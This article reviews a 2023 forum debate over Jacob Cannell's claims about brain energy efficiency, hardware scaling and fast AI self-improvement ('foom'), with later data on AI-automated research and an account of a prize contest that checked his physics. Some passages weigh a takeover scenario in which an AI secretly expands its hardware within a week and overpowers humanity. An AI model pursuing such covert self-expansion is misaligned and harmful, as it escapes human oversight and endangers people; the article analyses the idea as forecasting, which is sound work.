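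In 2023 Cannell thought it wasn't feasible to scale training to 10²⁷ operations "any time soon". Half a million B200s could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, so they would take about ten days to reach that total at full speed, or a month at a more realistic third of full speed.

Nvidia grew much more than the tenfold Cannell said the project would require. According to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026), Nvidia's data-centre business took in $89 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Even at $50,000 for each GPU and its share of the networking equipment, that is about 1.8 million GPUs in three months. Cannell had put the annual figure below 100,000.

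Habryka was right that hardware would expand quickly without any breakthrough in energy efficiency. But the expansion took more than three years and a great deal of money, and people directed it. An AI trying to do the same in secret within a week would have failed, which is the narrower claim Cannell was defending. His expectation that a model from such a data centre wouldn't easily overpower humanity has also held so far.

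Some of the figures in the thread are still far from being reached. In 2023 Habryka gave 60 per cent odds that someone would spend 100 billion dollars on a single training run within the next few years. Cannell calculated that spending that much in a month, at a rental price of $2,000 per GPU, would take 50 million GPUs and tens of gigawatts of power. Colossus 2 has roughly a hundredth as many GPUs.

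### Software and self-improvement since 2023

Cannell told Kokotajlo that essentially all recent progress in AI had come from hardware, and that most attempts to measure software progress had reached wrong conclusions. The best-known measurement since then contradicts him. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil (who had also rejected Cannell's thermodynamics) and colleagues analysed more than 200 results from models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. However, they attributed an even larger share of the overall improvement to growth in computing power, which gives Cannell some support.

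The eight-month halving time can be used to estimate how fast research would have to go for Yudkowsky's overnight foom. At that rate, a tenfold saving in computation takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. Each of Cannell's levels of capability takes ten times the computation of the one before, so an AI climbing one level a week without extra hardware would have to make 27 months of progress in seven days, about 115 times as fast as human researchers did.

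Automating part of the research gives a much smaller speed-up than one might expect. If AI does a fraction f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − f)

times faster. Automating half the work doubles the speed. A 115-fold speed-up requires AI to do more than 99 per cent of the work, and the formula ignores the time that experiments take on a limited number of chips.

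AI developers now publish figures that help estimate f. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, but writing code is only part of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if Claude had done that 26 per cent instantly, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times.

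An outside test found a similar gap between engineering and research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These figures favour Cannell's forecast of a rise over years, since they don't show an AI improving itself overnight. But the share went from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, and if it kept growing at that pace it would approach 100 per cent within another year or two. The speed-up also climbs steeply near the end, from 10 times at 90 per cent to 100 times at 99 per cent. Yudkowsky's two-year version of a takeoff is therefore compatible with the same evidence.

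Byrnes doubts that this kind of evidence is relevant to the question. In 2023 he agreed with Cannell that the cortex and the structures connected to it form a general learning system. But he thought the system did something fundamentally different from today's neural networks, and he wouldn't say what, because that might help someone build it. He said many of their other disagreements followed from this one, including those about how many GPUs a human-level AI would need and how suddenly it would arrive.

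He developed the idea in his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1*, where he expects a new, brain-like kind of AI to replace language models. It might look unimpressive until shortly before it became superintelligent, and getting from one stage to the other might take very little research and a modest amount of hardware. Two comments on the essay cited Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* on 25 June 2025, more than two years after Cannell wrote it.

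Byrnes's scenario doesn't need nanotechnology, and its machines could use far more energy than a brain. Cannell's calculation of how long each round of training takes would still apply if the new AI needed as much computation as he assumed. Byrnes expects it to need much less, and progress measured on language models can't show who is right.

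## How the physics claims were judged

Most people who followed the argument on the forum couldn't check the physics, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel said he couldn't either. He had admired Cannell's analysis since it came out and was puzzled that so few people had discussed it. On 26 April 2023, he offered $250 to anyone who would examine it seriously.

### The rules of the contest

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Gietelink Oldenziel asked for checks of any technical claim in *Brain Efficiency* or in Cannell's other posts and comments. He listed the Landauer limit, losses in wires, cooling, the memory of brains and computers, the end of Moore's law and the comparison of different kinds of chip. He would be the only judge, and would reward entries for taking the argument deeper than it had gone before, so even a mistaken objection could win if it drew out a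 new reply. People were welcome to discuss foom and doom, but this would earn them nothing.

Cannell matched the $250, and another member offered $75. Gietelink Oldenziel told one contributor that he would divide the money according to his own estimate of each person's Shapley value. In game theory, this is the amount a person adds to a joint result, averaged over every order in which the participants could have joined. For example, if a question and its answer are worth something only together, the person who asked and the person who answered each get half the credit.

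Gietelink Oldenziel thought DaemonicSigil's first reply to Cannell was a step in the right direction, but after reading Cannell's answer he decided that the reply hadn't seriously engaged with the technical material. In his view, DaemonicSigil had retreated to saying that exotic reversible computers might beat Cannell's limits, which Cannell had clearly restricted to ordinary computers. This overlooked their disagreement about the energy needed to erase a bit reliably. DaemonicSigil told Yudkowsky in the thread that he and Cannell still differed on this by a factor of about 50, and that he was still working through the mathematics. Gietelink Oldenziel asked DaemonicSigil how long he needed, so that he could enter the contest. DaemonicSigil finished in early May with a simulation of erasing a bit.

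### A bad-tempered thread

Byrnes first wrote that he didn't expect a prize and didn't want to spend time arguing about wires, because nothing important depended on them. Gietelink Oldenziel persuaded him to argue about them anyway. After exchanging about fifteen comments with Cannell, Byrnes gave up, still confused by Cannell's reasoning.

Others left because of the tone. The commenter who had compared synapses to particles in a box of gas stopped replying to Cannell after being told that one of his points was "just nonsense" and that he probably hadn't done enough reading. spxtr accused Cannell of ignoring his argument and said he would assume bad faith if it happened again. Cannell answered that he didn't feel obliged to respond to someone who wouldn't acknowledge that his model had made roughly correct predictions. spxtr then called the model a crackpot theory and said that engaging with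 it had been a mistake.

Gietelink Oldenziel reminded spxtr that he could do well in the contest without convincing Cannell, and pointed out to Cannell that spxtr was the second person to walk away. Erdil also found the tile model suspicious, but he criticised spxtr for doing little more than calling it unphysical. He said this didn't rule out a limit on wires of roughly the kind Cannell described. The complaint was fair, because although spxtr had explained why he thought the model confused two kinds of heat, he hadn't calculated how little energy a real wire could use.

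spxtr kept talking to the others and eventually did that calculation for a coaxial cable, using a manufacturer's figure and a standard formula. It was the most effective argument against the tile model in the thread, and he might never have made it if Erdil had simply deferred to his expertise.

### The awards

The *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* followed on 24 July. Cannell, Gietelink Oldenziel and another member, Eli Tyre, paid for the prizes. The four winners received $150 each, or $600 in total, for these reasons:

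- Byrnes took part patiently and with an open mind, and wrote a post setting out his views.
- DaemonicSigil did extensive calculations and computer experiments on the time and energy needed to erase a bit.
- spxtr wrote four important comments, the last of which was the cable calculation.
- Erdil kept pressing both sides to say exactly what they disagreed about, and was the first to suggest testing Cannell's limit on a cable.

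Three of the four awards were at least partly for arguments about wires, and the fourth was for the argument about erasure. None went to Wentworth for his objection about cooling or to anyone who had questioned how much a synapse computes. The contest produced no verdict on Cannell's choice of 8 bits for a synapse, the most important number in his energy estimate.

### The organiser's change of mind

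Gietelink Oldenziel gave his own opinion separately from the awards. He had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's perspective to give a talk on it, but he was now much more sceptical, as he hadn't realised how far Cannell's views were from those of academic physicists. He thought the tile model "seems likely invalid", and that Cannell should at least set out his claims in much more detail and submit them to peer review. He still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs in brains and computers sensible and important, and said they continued to influence his thinking about future hardware.

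The only reason he gives for changing his mind is that physicists disagree with Cannell. That is a sensible reason for someone who can't check the derivations, but it adds nothing to what the physicists had said.

In April he had defended Cannell on the grounds that the limits applied only to non-exotic computers, but in the July award post he wrote that Cannell placed the brain at "a fundamental physical frontier", without that restriction. Critics found this broader version easiest to attack, and Cannell was no longer defending it by then.

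### How much the verdict is worth

The award post refers to a "jury", but the winners were chosen without referees, based on what Gietelink Oldenziel called his own "layman" assessment. Cannell provided part of the funding, which would have been a serious conflict of interest if the money had gone to his supporters, but all of it went to people who had disputed his physics.

The contest's rules may have caused more bias. Someone who checked one of Cannell's calculations and found it correct would have had little to add, whereas an objection started a new line of argument. This kind of contest is good for finding weak points, but it can't measure how much of the analysis is sound.

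The winning entries hadn't been through peer review either. Byrnes wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he couldn't describe Cannell's model in his own words because he didn't understand it. For readers who couldn't judge the argument, he added a footnote listing his credentials, including a physics doctorate, a share in a transistor patent, and having read an entire textbook on transistor noise. spxtr described himself as a physicist working in nanoelectronics, but this is hard to verify because he used a pseudonym.

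Anyone can repeat his calculation, so it doesn't depend on his credentials. His broader judgement is less well supported. He wrote that he first thought *Brain Efficiency* was obviously wrong, and that when he looked again, he stopped at what he thought was a crucial mistake about wires and assumed the rest was wrong too.

spxtr found a real mistake in Cannell's argument. Other lengths in a copper wire are just as reasonable a choice for the length of a tile as the one Cannell picked. For example, the electrons that carry current are about 0.2 nanometres apart. At 1 electronvolt per tile, that length gives a loss of 800 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, far more than real chip wires lose.

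spxtr also endorsed Yudkowsky's sanity check, comparing it to rejecting a perpetual motion machine without studying the design. The comparison doesn't work, because the second law rules out perpetual motion but allows a brain to run close to the thermodynamic limit. Another participant objected to the sanity check itself. He said that one can reject an argument because it implies something false, but not merely because its conclusion is surprising, unless one refuses to be persuaded at all.

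Erdil was the most cautious of the winners. He thought both sides were strangely overconfident, since even the Landauer limit is hard to interpret properly. In his view, they should have kept a more open mind until there were experimental results.

### Checks by other specialists

Several people with relevant experience commented but did not win a prize. One, who had spent years on analogue control systems and now worked on AI chips, thought Cannell had ignored the brain's errors. He argued that if a synapse is accurate to only 4 bits, the brain can't distinguish options that differ by less than one part in 16, and a digital machine with a few more bits and fewer synapses could beat it on the same power. Cannell replied that chip designers were moving from 32 bits towards 4.

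The engineer's argument leaves out averaging. Random errors shrink with the square root of the number of signals averaged, so 256 synapses with 4-bit precision can together give an answer accurate to 8 bits. By Cannell's formula they use 256 charge carriers each, or 65,536 in total, the same number that a single 8-bit synapse needs. The brain can therefore reach 8-bit precision without using more carriers, though the engineer may still be right that a digital machine would do it with less energy.

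A commenter who seems to be a cognitive neuroscientist had checked Cannell's post when it first appeared but kept the results to himself. He thought it was probably about right given its assumptions, but he doubted two of them. He argued that evolution had to make brains that grow reliably in many species and with many variants of the same genes, which may matter more than saving energy, and that nobody knows whether the brain's computation is hard. As evidence, he noted that ResNet-50, a fairly small image-recognition network, can predict most of the variation in blood flow in the brains of people looking at the same pictures.

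Byrnes had already cited a paper in the thread arguing that such matches are weaker evidence than they seem. A brain scan also averages over a huge number of cells, so a network can predict the scan without doing everything the cells do. The same commenter praised Byrnes's post after it was published, but thought Cannell still had a good point that evolution and engineers had arrived at similar energy losses in their wiring.

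Vaniver first said from memory that the brain operates near maximum thermodynamic efficiency. After trying to redo the calculation, he edited his comment to say he thought a millionfold saving was plausible under some estimates of how much computation the brain does, but not under others.

Another member objected to Cannell's comparison of the brain's storage with a lifetime of sensory input, likening it to calculating someone's weight by adding up all the air, water and food they had ever taken in.

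### What Cannell conceded and what he maintained

Cannell answered nearly all his main critics, often at length, and Byrnes thanked him for his extraordinary patience. Cannell conceded points about wording and side issues more readily than about his main conclusions.

| Subject | What he conceded | What he maintained |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit | Reversible computers could in theory use less energy | Conventional computers can't get far below 1 electronvolt |
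| Wires | "Fundamental" was the wrong word, and larger wires can do better | Tiny wires must trade energy against size and speed |
| Cooling | The brain is nowhere near the technological limits | Shrinking it would still concentrate its heat |
| Synapses | He wasn't certain that they are close to the thermodynamic limit | They make reasonably good trade-offs |
| Foom | Nobody can prove or disprove it | An efficient brain makes it less likely |

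In the thread, he told critics of the tile model that he was working on a clearer account of it. When he explained himself again in June under Byrnes's post, one reader found him much clearer but thought he was walking back some of his stronger statements.

He made his most useful concession about synapses while arguing with the commenter who had raised the box of gas. He said the best version of the critic's position was that nobody can be sure how efficiently the brain uses its computing capacity. But he thought the burden of proof was now on the critics because, he said, researchers had made great progress by building networks that resemble the brain, and the best chips still used more energy than the brain did. Both points compare the brain only with present technology.

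### After the contest

Readers of the award post mostly welcomed the contest, but some wanted to know why the physics mattered. One thought that the power an AI needs would determine who could build it. If the minimum were about 10 kilowatts, he argued, governments could hope to stop individuals from building dangerous AI at home. Another replied that a powerful desktop computer already uses about 1 kilowatt and a single data-centre rack about 10, and that a hundred racks would fit in a medium-sized industrial basement. The first reader accepted that companies could easily reach those levels, but still thought that most individuals couldn't.

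Gietelink Oldenziel suggested a second contest, on Yudkowsky's views about nanotechnology. A commenter who had written about the subject asked who would defend those views. He was willing to debate Yudkowsky but doubted that Yudkowsky wanted to. The first contest had worked largely because Cannell answered almost everyone.

By March 2025, the forum listed four pages linking to the contest announcement, all from 2023. They were Byrnes's post, the award post, a comment on an essay arguing that transformative AI by 2043 was very unlikely, and a proposal about the forum's voting points. But people were still citing Cannell's own work, for example in the comments on Byrnes's essay about foom in June 2025.

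The most expert review of a winning entry was Michael Frank's comment on DaemonicSigil's post. Frank accepted the low energy figure for erasing a bit in theory but left open whether a real device could reach it.
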